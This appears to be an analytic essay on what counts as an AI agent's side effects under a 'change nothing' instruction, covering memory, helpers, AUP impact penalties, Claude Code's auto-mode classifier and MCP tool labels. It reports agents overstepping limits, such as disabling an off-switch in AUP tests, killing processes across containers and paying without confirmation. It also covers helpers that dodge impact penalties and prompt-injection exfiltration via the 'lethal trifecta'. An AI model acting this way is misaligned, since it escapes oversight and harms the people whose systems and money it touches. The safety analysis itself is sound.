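After the job, someone has to decide whether to keep the file. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the reviewing model approves or blocks most actions. Its default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, as well as deletions from shared scratch folders that select files by pattern or age instead of by name. These rules depend on who made a file and when, not on whether the file is part of the agent. Under them, the accounts agent could presumably delete its plan by name at the end of the job, but a later session would have to treat the same file with more care. It would be better to keep the plan until the auditor has seen it.

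If the file wrongly marks April as checked and the report therefore misses an error, the agent has failed to do its job. The exemption allows the agent to write the file but doesn't excuse the consequences of relying on it.

### Lasting memory

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. The agent or its scaffold saves a note, may later merge it with others or delete it, and loads it when it seems relevant. Drawing on Clark and Chalmers, van Duijn and colleagues compare this kind of storage to a notebook. Unlike a plan file, a memory is meant to affect work that nobody has asked for yet.

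Even a true and harmless note can do this, because it takes up room. In the trip-planning experiment, the store never lost anything, but the models repeatedly saved the same requirement in different words, and a search returned only eight items. Whenever a model missed a requirement, it had saved more than ten items, and duplicates had pushed the missing one out of the search results. Most scores therefore rose when the memory tool discarded duplicates.

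The accounts agent's memory could have the same problem. Claude Code loads only the opening part of its memory index, so a new line near the top can push an older one past the cutoff. Saving the note about refunds might leave a later session without some other note.

A store affects what an agent does as well as what it can recite. In Khan and Lipizzi's security-alert task, slow memory checks led the agent to repeat its work. Even a 15-millisecond delay made it reinvestigate about 1.5 of the 12 repeated alerts on average.

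Stored advice can also be wrong, or right only in some situations. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested how often such advice makes an agent perform worse. Their agent first attempted training tasks, such as household chores in a text-based game and everyday jobs in simulated apps. Five memory systems extracted lessons from these attempts, and the agent then used the lessons on new tasks.

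The researchers looked at 355 cases in which the agent failed a task with memory after solving it three times out of three without memory. A language model acting as judge traced 52% of these failures to a lesson that the agent had followed. The lesson was wrong in 70 cases, and in 41 it was sound but didn't apply to the task. One false lesson was that a task with a lamp was finished once the object was next to the lit lamp. The record of the attempt it came from contradicted this, but the agent had only the lesson.

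Agents also fail for no obvious reason. When the researchers reran the agent without any memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. Memory clearly helped overall, too. The average score was 79.5 without memory and 90.2 with the researchers' own system, which links every lesson to a full record of the attempt. With the same lessons but no links, it was 87.0. The links also reduced failures on tasks the agent could normally solve from 6.5% to 4.5%.

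The note about refunds could easily go wrong the way the 41 sound lessons did. Perhaps the firm enters refunds as negative sales in its shop but not on its website. An agent might notice the difference if it could look up the job the note came from.

This creates some tension with the extended mind. Lee and colleagues improved the agent's memory by giving it a reason to doubt what it remembered. Dos Santos and Oliveira (2026) go further in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* by telling the model to treat its memories as hints and to trust what it can currently observe whenever the two conflict. On a set of simulated science tasks, adding this memory raised the average score only from 51.67 to 53.83, and it lowered scores on the longest tasks. A memory like this fails the criterion of automatic endorsement by design.

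A memory can influence an agent that doesn't automatically endorse it. In the psychological tests of *mini-psych-agent* (2026), memory made agents more likely than people to repeat their earlier decisions. An agent can also know something and fail to act on it, so *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests separately whether an agent can report a user's stored preference and whether it follows that preference. Clark and Chalmers would count a note as a belief only if it guides action in the right way.

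One might think that saving a note is harmless because anyone can delete it later. That is true only until a session uses it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an error can outlive the note that contained it:

1. An agent saves a mistaken rule.
2. A later session follows the rule, and the scaffold saves a record of what it did.
3. The memory system draws new rules from that record, and one of them contains the same mistake.

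Deleting the original rule at this point leaves both the record and the new rule in place. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They found associations between earlier and later rules, which fit the explanation but don't prove it. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it would be worse for the accounts agent, because the later session may also have entered some refunds in the ledger.

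Their remedy is to keep the records of past jobs but not the rules drawn from them. For each new job, the agent works out advice from the records of similar jobs and discards the advice afterwards. This gave the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that memories get worse as a model keeps rewriting them and that keeping the original episodes is a safer default.

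The firm could take this as a reason to drop the note, since it has to keep the transcript anyway and a later session could read there how the firm enters refunds. But then the transcript would be a memory as well. Zhou and colleagues observe that the traces an agent leaves while using its skills can later become part of its memory, and Wang and colleagues admit that errors can still spread through the records they keep. A transcript that only the auditor reads is a log, but if the scaffold starts searching old transcripts for advice, every job the agent does will influence later ones, including those in which it was told to change nothing.

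*Layered Mutability* (2026) considers an agent whose description of itself somebody edits and later restores. It suggests that the 50 memories the agent built up in between may carry the changed behaviour forward. Clearing those memories too resets the agent completely, because everything it had learned was in the text and the model now receives exactly the same input as it did at the start. But this reset does not reverse changes the agent made to a ledger in the meantime, or help a bookkeeper who has come to rely on a note.

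I would treat the note in item 3 as forbidden unless the firm has allowed it.

The note exists to change later work, and other people will see the results of that work, so it matters little whether the note is part of the agent. Switching on the memory feature months ago is weak evidence of permission, since "change nothing" is the more recent and more specific instruction. The agent can easily use its report to mention the treatment of refunds and ask whether to remember it. The firm can also make the memory folder read-only for the job, as Lee and colleagues did when their agent worked on new tasks.

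The case against the note is stronger if several employees share the folder. The agent might then apply a rule from the accounts job when it drafts a customer letter for a colleague in sales who doesn't know that job took place.

If a later session enters refunds wrongly because of the note, that session made the entry, but the accounts job contributed to it, whether the two sessions are one agent or two. To establish this, an auditor has to trace the wrong entry to the note, and the note to the job that produced it. A link like the one Lee and colleagues attach to every lesson would connect the note to the job.

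### The shared archive

The invoices in item 4 are a retrieval store that other people wrote. In a typical system, software turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It does the same with the agent's query, finds the closest matches and adds them to the context. The agent never writes to the archive, but each search raises the access counters of some invoices.

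Mainen adds a condition to the usual criteria for an extended mind. An outside store extends a model only if the model consults it and treats it as authoritative, rather than relying on what it already knows. By this standard the archive is a better candidate than the agent's notes, because the agent can settle a dispute about a ledger entry with an invoice but not with a note. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that the agent may alter the invoices. Other people depend more on a shared record when it is more authoritative, so the agent has more reason to leave it alone.

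Even if nobody cares about the counters, some search software uses them to decide which results to show first. For example, the archive might add 0.01 to an invoice's score each time someone opens it.

| | Match with the bookkeeper's query | Times opened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice A, before the job | 0.80 | 12 | 0.92 |
| Invoice B, before the job | 0.81 | 12 | 0.93 |
| Invoice A, after the agent opens it twice | 0.80 | 14 | 0.94 |

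The bookkeeper's search puts B first before the job and A first afterwards, although the agent only read. As with the shared exchange-rate cache, the effect requires a second reader.

Testing an agent's memory can also change it, so Wang and colleagues froze the memory and everything connected with it while they measured performance. A firm can similarly give the agent a way to search that doesn't update the counters. Making the invoices read-only isn't enough if the counters are in a separate database. Giving the agent its own copy of the archive would protect the counters, but the firm would then have a second set of confidential invoices to look after.

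If the firm can't turn the counting off, the verdict on item 4 depends on what the counters do. The firm's request for a check of its accounts implicitly allows the agent to look up invoices, along with the routine record-keeping that involves. The agent can therefore go ahead if the counters are only statistics, but it should ask first if they affect search results or determine which invoices the firm throws away. Either way, the higher count is an external effect that the agent caused by choosing to search, even though the archive's software changed the number.

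## Code the agent writes and helpers it starts

When the accounts agent searches the archive, it raises an access counter and changes nothing else. The script in item 5 leaves a process running, which can keep changing things for as long as the computer is on. How much trouble code or a helper can cause depends on how long it lasts and what determines its next step.

| Case | After the agent stops acting | What determines the next step |
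|---|---|---|
| Code written but not run | Nothing happens unless someone or something else runs it | Whoever runs it, if anyone does |
| Code run once in a temporary folder | Nothing more happens, though files may remain | The code, until it finishes |
| A process that outlives the session | It carries on | The code |
| A helper agent | It carries on until it finishes or someone stops it | A model, which responds to whatever it reads |

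### Code that runs once or not at all

A script that nobody has run is a text file. Saving one in the agent's own folder is like saving the plan file there, a kind of use the firm allowed when it set the folder aside. But the computer runs the scripts in some folders automatically, for example every time it starts. Saving a script there changes what the computer will do, even before the script runs.

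Claude Code's auto mode makes a similar distinction between writing code and running it. The agent can usually write a file in the project folder without review. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when the agent tries to run code, a classifier model judges it by what it would do rather than by how harmless the command that starts it looks.

The rules are stricter for files that another system will run later. Suppose the agent edits a configuration file so that an automatic publishing system would send a password to a new destination. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier blocks the agent from committing that edit (saving it to the project's history), even if the commit doesn't set anything running. To lift the block, the user has to approve what the file will do when it runs, not just the commit.

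Code that runs once and stops is the easiest to audit. For example, a script might open a set of ledgers, add them up, write the totals to a temporary folder and end. It uses some processor time, and an auditor can inspect any files it leaves behind.

Clean-up is probably the riskiest step. Scripts often store a folder's name in a variable and later use that variable to delete the folder, so a wrong value can delete the wrong folder. Claude Code blocks a forced deletion of this kind if the classifier can't determine where the value came from. The agent can then retry with the actual path written out, which the classifier can check.

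### Doing nothing while a process runs

Suppose the process from item 5 writes 50 megabytes of temporary data to the firm's disk every hour. The disk has 2,000 megabytes free when the agent sends its report at 5 p.m. on Thursday. The agent takes only null actions from then on, but the disk is full by 9 a.m. on Saturday.

The do-nothing constraint compares this with a world in which the agent never acted, so the full disk is an external effect. But at every step after the report, the stepwise inaction baseline compares two cases in which the agent is idle and the process is running, so the penalty is zero. Any penalty for the full disk therefore has to be applied at the step when the agent started the process.

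The size of the agent's penalty then depends on how many steps ahead the comparison is made. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that will shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps, and whose only auxiliary reward is for staying on. If it disables the switch at once, a one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, because an idle agent could still disable the switch at the next step. Comparing with shutdown itself would give a penalty of 250 at their usual discount rate. In their tests, the version of AUP with no look-ahead disabled the switch.

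The versions with look-ahead followed events to the ninth step. If each step were an hour, the comparison would reach 2 a.m. on Friday, when the firm's disk would still have 1,550 megabytes free and the process would look harmless.

Once the process is running, AUP can discourage the agent from stopping it. AUP penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, and stopping the process may leave the agent more able to pursue them than idling would, because the disk stays usable.

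A helper that is still working when the first agent goes idle creates the same problem, and its actions are harder to predict. A programmer can often tell what a script will do by looking at its code, but a helper's next step depends on what it has just read.

### Helpers and the AUP penalty

AUP and relative reachability both measure what the agent itself could achieve. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong examined what happens to these measures when an agent can start a helper.

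According to Naiff and Goel's summary of his results, a penalty that discourages the agent from losing abilities still works when there is a helper. A penalty that discourages it from gaining abilities can fail, because it counts only what the agent could do and not what an independent helper could do. If the agent commands the helper, the penalty also counts what the agent could achieve by giving it orders, so no one has to identify the helper.

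A small example with AUP shows the size of the gap. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and after a null action the agent could collect 10 of one and 5 of the other. Starting a helper earns 1 towards the agent's job, and the weight λ is 2. If the agent commands the helper, it could collect 18 and 9 instead:

PENALTY = |18 − 10| + |9 − 5| = 12

PENALTY / SCALE = 12 / 15 = 0.8

Score = 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6

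If the helper is independent, the two values stay at 10 and 5, so the penalty is 0 and the score is 1. The null action scores 0, so the agent starts an independent helper but not one it could command.

Making the agent more cautious doesn't help. If the designer raises λ to 10, the commanded helper scores −7 and the independent one still scores 1. With λ below 1.25, the commanded helper scores better than doing nothing, but the independent helper scores higher at any positive λ.

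*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) is more optimistic. It predicts that when resources are limited and the environment is uncertain, penalties that preserve an agent's flexibility will lead it to build only helpers it can easily stop or redirect. One example is a penalty for losing an ability. This is compatible with Armstrong's result, as we can see by adding a helper that uses up some of the agent's resources and a column for a penalty on losses alone.

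| Helper | Auxiliary values | Score under AUP | Score if only losses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (null action) | 10 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Commanded | 18 and 9 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Independent | 10 and 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent, uses up some resources | 8 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If independent helpers reduce what the agent can do, a penalty on losses makes it prefer a helper it can command. But such a penalty lacks AUP's protection against an agent disabling its off-switch. Naiff and Goel add that it lets an agent become powerful, and a powerful agent can do great damage without losing any of its own options.

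The problem is much smaller for measures of the state of the world rather than the agent's abilities, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of variables. If a helper edits the ledger, the change counts no matter who commands the helper. Naiff and Goel conclude that whether the agent creates a helper is irrelevant to such measures. Armstrong, however, found that a helper can neutralise them under the stepwise baseline, where the penalty disappears as soon as the agent goes idle, though not under the inaction baseline.

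The firm's instruction is about changes to the world and uses the inaction baseline, so it already covers whatever a helper does.

### Control compared with trust

Armstrong counts a helper's abilities as the agent's if the agent controls the helper. Clark and Chalmers's test for whether a notebook is part of Otto's mind is mostly about trust and availability, so the two tests can give different results. The accounts agent controls the helper in item 6 through its prompt, but the helper exists for only a few minutes, too briefly to be constantly available, and a careful agent would check the helper's summary before trusting it. Another program might be available at every step and completely trusted by the agent, yet take no orders from it. That program could meet Clark's conditions, but AUP wouldn't count what the program can do on its own.

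Although control is a sensible measure of how much an agent could bring about, it is a poor test of what the agent has done. Someone who releases the handbrake of a car parked on a hill has no control over where it goes next, but is still responsible for the crash. Similarly, giving up control of a helper doesn't excuse the agent that started it, and if anything makes matters worse.

Naiff and Goel point out that an agent could avoid the same kind of penalty by persuading a person to act for it. In the accounts job this is mostly welcome, because the firm wants the bookkeeper to read the report and correct the ledger if she agrees with it. Unlike the process in item 5, she can also check the report and refuse.

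### The boulder objection

Armstrong objects that AUP can't be repaired simply by adding the helper's power to the agent's, because the designer would first have to say what counts as a helper. He imagines a boulder that the agent has set rolling past a button. Measuring the boulder's power would mean asking what would happen if it decided to turn towards the button, which makes no sense because the laws of physics fix its path. But a simple program's code fixes what it does just as firmly, so it is hard to say why the program should count as a helper if the boulder doesn't.

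The process in item 5 is quite like the boulder, since it repeats the same few steps whatever happens. The helper in item 6 is less like the boulder, because a different prompt would have given it a different task. Many cases fall in between, such as a script that queries a language model once an hour.

One could avoid defining a helper by penalising any increase in what anyone could achieve. But this penalty would also cover people, so the agent would have a reason to stop them from becoming more capable.

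Another response to Armstrong starts from how people assign responsibility. If a couple's son breaks a vase, whether his parents are to blame depends on his age and much else, and a robust impact measure may need similar detail about its surroundings. Turner disagrees because he thinks responsibility is irrelevant to measuring impact. He may be right, since a disk is equally full whoever filled it. But a firm that finds its disk full also wants to know who filled it, and answering that requires some idea of responsibility.

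Turner proposed basing the penalty on the agent's ability to do its main job instead of on auxiliary rewards. This would make it harder for an agent to use a helper to become much better at its job without being penalized. Armstrong replied that the penalty still vanishes whenever the agent takes the null action, and Turner listed this among the remaining problems.

A more recent approach avoids having to define a helper by treating starting one as a separate kind of action. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the agent a "spawn" action that starts a new process from source code, model weights or a prompt. The formal description of the world then lists every active helper the agent has spawned, so nobody has to judge whether a moving object is one. Each helper inherits the first agent's values, which rank obeying the human, keeping the off-switch working,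 telling the truth and following a version of AUP above getting the job done.

This works as long as every helper starts through the spawn action. An office agent that can run shell commands has many other ways to start a program, and someone has to recognise those as spawning too. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can overwrite a helper's values, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave, although it is possible to check the agent's behaviour over a fixed number of steps. Nayebi doesn't present the framework as ready to use with current language models.

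The boulder is less of a problem for a firm with a do-nothing constraint than for AUP, because the firm can forbid the agent to leave anything running, whether it's a helper, a program or a boulder.

### Who made it, and when

Claude Code's auto mode determines what an agent may dispose of based on who made it and when. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since August 2026, so this rule affects many people's work.

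By default, the agent may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session. The classifier protects files that existed before the session. It also blocks the agent from deleting other stored resources, such as a database, that it didn't create in the session, unless the user named them.

An agent may stop a job it started a minute ago on a distant computer, even though the job is hardly part of the agent. Who created something seems a better basis for permission than whether the agent trusts or relies on it, because people can check a log to see who created it, and relying on the firm's old files wouldn't give the agent permission to change them.

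The main weakness is that agents make mistakes about what is theirs. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked up the running jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger case, in which the classifier stopped an agent that tried to kill processes across about two thousand groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of chips.

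The classifier can't always determine who made something either. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't sway the classifier by claiming that a file is its own, and hostile text in a file is less likely to mislead the classifier. But if the agent tries to delete job "abc123", which the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

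Anthropic's early tests included 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. People do much worse, at least when they have to approve one command after another. In a later experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones. They caught 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 89%.

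The provenance rule may not protect a file that the agent made and other people now use. Suppose the agent's script writes its totals to a new file in a shared folder, and the bookkeeper then links her spreadsheet to that file. Later in the same session, the agent tidies up and deletes the file by name, and her spreadsheet stops working. The rule doesn't clearly block the deletion, because the agent created the file during that session. If the agent had waited until a new session the next morning, the rule would have protected the file, even if nobody had ever opened it.

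Anthropic's rule for commits handles this better. An agent may amend its latest commit, replacing it with a corrected version, if it made that commit in the current session. After the agent pushes the commit to a shared server, the classifier blocks changes to the contents but still lets the agent reword the description. Other people may have copied the commit by then, and the rule doesn't require anyone to check whether they have.

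A similar rule for files would let the agent delete a file it made in the session without asking, unless it had already put the file somewhere other people could open it. This would protect some files that nobody uses, but the agent could avoid most of the inconvenience by keeping temporary files in its own folder. The rule would also fit McMahan's account of withdrawing aid, on which destroying something already in use does harm even if the person destroying it also provided it.

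The provenance rule covers only what an agent is allowed to destroy. Even if an agent is allowed to delete a job it started, it may not have been allowed to start it.

### The script and the helper in the accounts job

The firm can accept most of item 5, because running a script to add up the ledgers is a reasonable way to check the accounts. Ideally the script has read-only access to the ledgers, so a mistake in the code can't alter a figure.

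Leaving the process running breaks the do-nothing constraint unless the firm has agreed to it, even if the process looks harmless. The firm asked for a report and would expect the agent's effects on its computer to end when the report is done. Scheduling the script to run every night would be just as bad, although no process would be running in between. Anthropic puts such scheduled jobs in the same group of blocked actions as turning off logging.

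The agent should therefore stop the process and check that the process has stopped before sending the report. It should identify the process by its number, since the bookkeeper may be running a program with the same name. If somebody has started to rely on the process, the agent should leave it alone and ask. Anything the process does in the meantime still counts as the agent's doing.

In item 6, the agent may start the helper if the helper is under the same instruction to change nothing, has no wider permissions than the agent, and finishes before the agent reports. The first condition is easy to miss. Anthropic explains that inside a helper's session, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so everything in them looks authorised. If the agent writes "check the 2024 accounts and fix any errors", the helper and the model reviewing its actions may not know that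 the firm wanted no fixes.

Claude Code checks for this at three points. The classifier reviews the task before the helper starts, when it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It then applies the same rules to the helper's actions as to the first agent's, and ignores any looser permission mode in the helper's settings. When the helper finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, because a helper with a harmless task can still read a file containing hostile instructions and follow them. If this review finds a problem, the first agent gets a warning along with the results. The warning comes too late to prevent a change, but the agent can still tell the firm.

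If the helper edits a ledger, the accounts agent has broken the do-nothing constraint, even if all it did was send a prompt and read a summary. The agent is plainly at fault if its prompt left out the instruction to change nothing, and less to blame if the helper ignored that instruction, but in both cases the ledger changed because of what the agent started. The agent may not know about the edit, so it shouldn't rely on the helper's summary to report that nothing has changed. The firm should check the scaffold's log of the helper's actions instead.

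Under this constraint, the agent needs the firm's explicit permission to start any helper it can't stop. Anthropic's default rules similarly block an agent from launching another agent that runs without human approval or a sandbox. In the AUP example, by contrast, the independent helper ranked above the commanded one.

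## Tools, outside services and their outputs

The firm can stop a helper agent and read a log of what it did, but it can't do either with the exchange-rate service in item 7, because another company runs it. The agent sees only the request and the answer, though several things change in between.

### One call, step by step

Suppose an entry in the ledger looks wrong, and the agent wants to know what a euro cost in dollars on 31 March 2025. With invented figures, the call might go like this:

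1. **Request.** The model writes a tool call, and the scaffold sends it over the internet with the firm's access key. The provider now knows that somebody at the firm is interested in that date.
2. **Log.** The provider's server records the time, the key and the question.
3. **Quota.** The firm's plan allows 1,000 requests a month, and the number left drops from 412 to 411.
4. **Charge.** The provider adds three cents to the firm's next bill.
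5. **Result.** The server returns the number 1.08, and the scaffold adds it to the agent's context.

The log, the quota and the charge are records on the provider's computers, and each could matter to someone. If the quota runs out on the 29th, for example, the service will refuse the bookkeeper's next request. But the request doesn't change the exchange rate, so most programmers would probably call it read-only.

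### HTTP's safe methods

HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, sorts requests by method. GET fetches something, POST sends data for the server to process, and DELETE removes something. GET is a "safe" method, meaning that the client (the program sending the request) neither requests nor expects any change to what it fetches. The server may still make changes of its own. It normally logs the request, and a GET request for an advertising link often charges the advertiser's account.

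This definition is meant to let search engines visit pages automatically, and browsers fetch some pages before anyone clicks on them, without doing harm. It works only if website owners follow it. If an owner sets up an address ending in "do=delete" that deletes a page in response to GET, a search engine that follows every link will delete pages although nobody asked it to.

*The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a new safe method for questions too long to fit in a web address. A QUERY request is safe "with regard to the target resource", the thing the client is asking about. The server may still create something in response, such as an address where the client can fetch the answer again.

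The exchange-rate service's target resource is presumably the table of rates. The firm's quota and bill are separate records, so the request can be safe even if it costs the firm money.

HTTP's definition also covers responsibility. In a post to the standard's working group mailing list, Kyle Rose quotes an earlier edition, under which the client did not request the server's additional behaviour "and cannot be held accountable for it". Rose suggests this is because the client can't know what the server is doing.

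That excuse is fair for a browser but weaker for the accounts agent if the service publishes its prices, because the agent could then expect the charge even though it wanted only the rate. And the do-nothing constraint covers the charge whether or not the agent expected it.

### Whose environment a tool leaves alone

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. A server is a program that provides tools, and it can attach four labels to each tool it provides. The MCP project's blog describes the labels roughly as follows.

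| Label | Question it answers | Assumed answer if the label is missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unmodified? | No |
| destructiveHint | If it makes changes, are they destructive rather than additive? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to call again with the same inputs? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it interact with an open world of external entities? | Yes |

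In the first row, "its environment" means the tool's environment, which for the exchange-rate tool could be at least three things. It could be the table of rates, which the call doesn't change. It could be everything on the provider's computers, including the firm's bill, which the call does change. Or it could be the firm's own computer, where the call changes only the agent's context and transcript. An honest provider could therefore label the tool as changing its environment or as not changing it.

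None of these readings depends on what counts as part of the agent. A tool that saves a note to the agent's memory modifies the tool's environment, so it isn't read-only, even if the memory is part of the agent. A tool correctly labelled read-only can still cost the firm money. So restricting the agent to read-only tools would forbid some changes that a do-nothing constraint might exempt, and allow others that the constraint forbids.

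| Change | HTTP safe method | Tool labelled read-only | Do-nothing constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange rate itself | Not allowed | Not allowed | External effect |
| Log entry at the provider | Allowed | Probably allowed | External effect |
| Quota and bill | Allowed | Unclear | External effect |
| Note in the agent's memory | Does not apply | Not allowed | Depends on the agent boundary |

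The openWorldHint label describes how far a tool reaches. A web search is open-world even though it changes nothing on the web, while a tool that searches one fixed database may be closed. Depending on where the server runs, "external" might mean anything beyond the local machine or anything outside the company's network. The label also matters after the call, because text from outside may contain instructions that an attacker has planted. The project advises treating whatever counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

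The project also discusses a danger that no single label reveals, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta. If an agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, an attacker can trick it into sending the data out. The accounts agent could easily meet all three conditions, because it reads the ledgers, opens invoices written by other companies and sends queries to the outside exchange-rate service. Those queries can carry private data out even if the tool that sends them changes nothing.

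A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files, so clients must not rely on these labels unless they trust the server. During the design discussions, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The designers settled on calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. If a firm needs a guarantee, the project recommends network controls or a sandbox.

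A label can also be true of some calls and false of others. The exchange-rate service might include the first 1,000 requests in its monthly fee and charge only for the rest, so a call could be free on the 10th and cost three cents on the 30th. Today, a tool's labels are the same for every call. An interest group that the Model Context Protocol project set up in April 2026 lists labels that change between calls among its open questions.

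### What 98,291 tools declare

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied how servers use the labels. They took a snapshot of the protocol's official registry on 27 July 2026 and contacted all 9,234 servers that offered a remote connection. About half returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291.

Of all the tools, 74.0% had at least one label, largely because a single publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and put all four labels on every one, apparently from a template. Among other publishers' tools, 47.2% had no label.

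The label about destruction applies only to tools that can change something. Just 12.9% of all tools were ones it applied to and had the label, and 3.1% were labelled destructive. Excluding the dominant publisher hardly changes either figure. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so the census records what servers declare without testing whether it is true.

A firm that followed the cautious defaults would have to treat nearly half of the other publishers' tools as possibly destructive. That would be safe, but it would probably produce so many approval requests that people stopped reading them. Even a full set of labels wouldn't tell the firm the exchange-rate tool's price, which is what it most wants to know, because none of the four labels covers price.

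### Effect types and footprints

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) use a finer classification in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office where every tool is labelled with one of four kinds of effect, and each kind has a rule for the agent.

| Effect | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer from its inputs alone | Turning "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it for a value you already know |
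| Read | Looks at stored data without changing it | Listing emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed in between |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Moving a meeting | Read what you are about to change first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Sending an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Kovalenko and Redchych classify actions as destructive by their consequences, and the category covers anything that deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients have read it.

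They don't discuss reads that cost money. Looking up an exchange rate is a read, but paying for the lookup moves money, so the query seems to belong in the destructive category too. Asking the firm to approve every three-cent query would be tiresome, but the agent could ask once for the whole job.

Each tool also declares a footprint, a list of the resources it reads and writes, with blanks for the details of a particular call. The tool that moves a meeting reads and writes "event:{event_id}". Nobody has published a footprint for the firm's exchange-rate tool, but it might look like this:

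reads: rate:{currency}:{date}

writes: log:{provider}, quota:{firm}, bill:{firm}

The footprint lists the rate on its first line and the bill on its second, so the firm can allow one and refuse the other without deciding whether the whole call is read-only. A complete list of writes also gives the call a frame condition, which means that everything not on the list must stay unchanged. But a provider could leave something out of a footprint as easily as it could label a call falsely.

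In EffectWorld the declarations are true by design, so a program can replay an agent's calls and check that the agent followed three rules. Every destructive call must follow a proposal that the user confirmed. The agent must not repeat a write if doing so would cause another change, and it must read a thing before changing it. A task also fails if the agent changed anything unrelated to its goal.

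Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on correct solutions from this office and public examples of tool use. Before training, the model solved 53% of the office tasks and made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks. After training, it solved 99% and broke none of the rules.

They then tested the model in a simulated online shop whose tools it had never seen. Success rose from 74% to as much as 83%, so some of what it had learned carried over, but the habit of asking first carried over less well. The original model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 shopping tasks, while the trained versions made 24 or 37, depending on the training data. When asked to buy something, the trained models paid without confirming first in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks, and they paid again when the user objected to the wording of the answer. Three other small models also made more unconfirmed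 calls in the shop after training.

This is probably because the models saw the tools' names and descriptions but never the declarations. They seem to have learned to ask before using tools with particular names. Kovalenko and Redchych tried adding the effects to the descriptions and renaming the office tools in a third of the office examples, but this only reduced the unconfirmed calls from 24 to 19. They conclude that "effect discipline stays tied to the tools it was learned on".

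The largest model tested has 4 billion parameters. Most commercial agents use far larger models, which may generalise better. In the shop, the original model asked more reliably than the trained ones, so the problem may be narrow training rather than small size. For the accounts job, the result is a reason to have the scaffold block the payment until the firm agrees, whatever the agent has learned about asking.

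### Paying twice

Sometimes the result never arrives, and the agent can't tell whether its request was lost or the service charged the firm and only the reply was lost. Trofimov and Novikov describe three possible responses, each of which can go wrong. If the agent sends the request again, the firm may pay twice. If it carries on as though the request had worked, something the job needs may be missing. If it asks for a refund, it may get money back for a charge that never happened. It could also wait, but then it still won't know whether the firm was charged.

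In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how often agents duplicate an action in this situation. Nine models worked with six simulated services, such as billing and email, over 25,930 runs in which Li introduced various faults. The results for the six strongest models depended heavily on the fault.

| Fault | Runs in which the agent's action happened twice |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | 0.5% |
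| The request was still on its way when the agent's wait timed out | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

When an action succeeds but the reply is lost, a careful agent checks whether the action took effect and then moves on. The same check fails when the request is still on its way. Suppose a request to pay an invoice times out at noon. The agent checks at 12:01, finds no payment and sends the request again. Thirty seconds later the original request also goes through, and the firm pays twice.

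Li proves that checking can't prevent this unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. If an agent always finishes within some time T when its first request is lost, it must resend the request before T is up. If the first request is instead delayed and takes effect only after T, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost until then, so it resends the request too.

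Waiting helps if delays are short and predictable. When every late request took effect after exactly 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour got the right result in only 84%.

A better solution is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request so that the service acts on it only once, even if it receives several copies. Offering keys for every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents attached them without prompting in 98% of runs, and most of the remaining duplicates came from first attempts that had no key.

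Agents also made fewer duplicates with services that gave them no way to check what had happened. For actions that weren't naturally safe to repeat, the duplicate rate was 13% without a way to check and around 30% with one. Without one, the stronger agents usually asked a human operator, who could find out. When they could check for themselves, they trusted what they saw, even if it was out of date.

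If an agent sends a payment request twice, the second payment is its doing, even though it meant to pay once. If it sends one request and the network delivers it twice, the second payment is still an external effect, because it wouldn't have happened without the agent. But the agent is hardly to blame for it, unless the service offered a key for detecting duplicate requests and the agent didn't use one.

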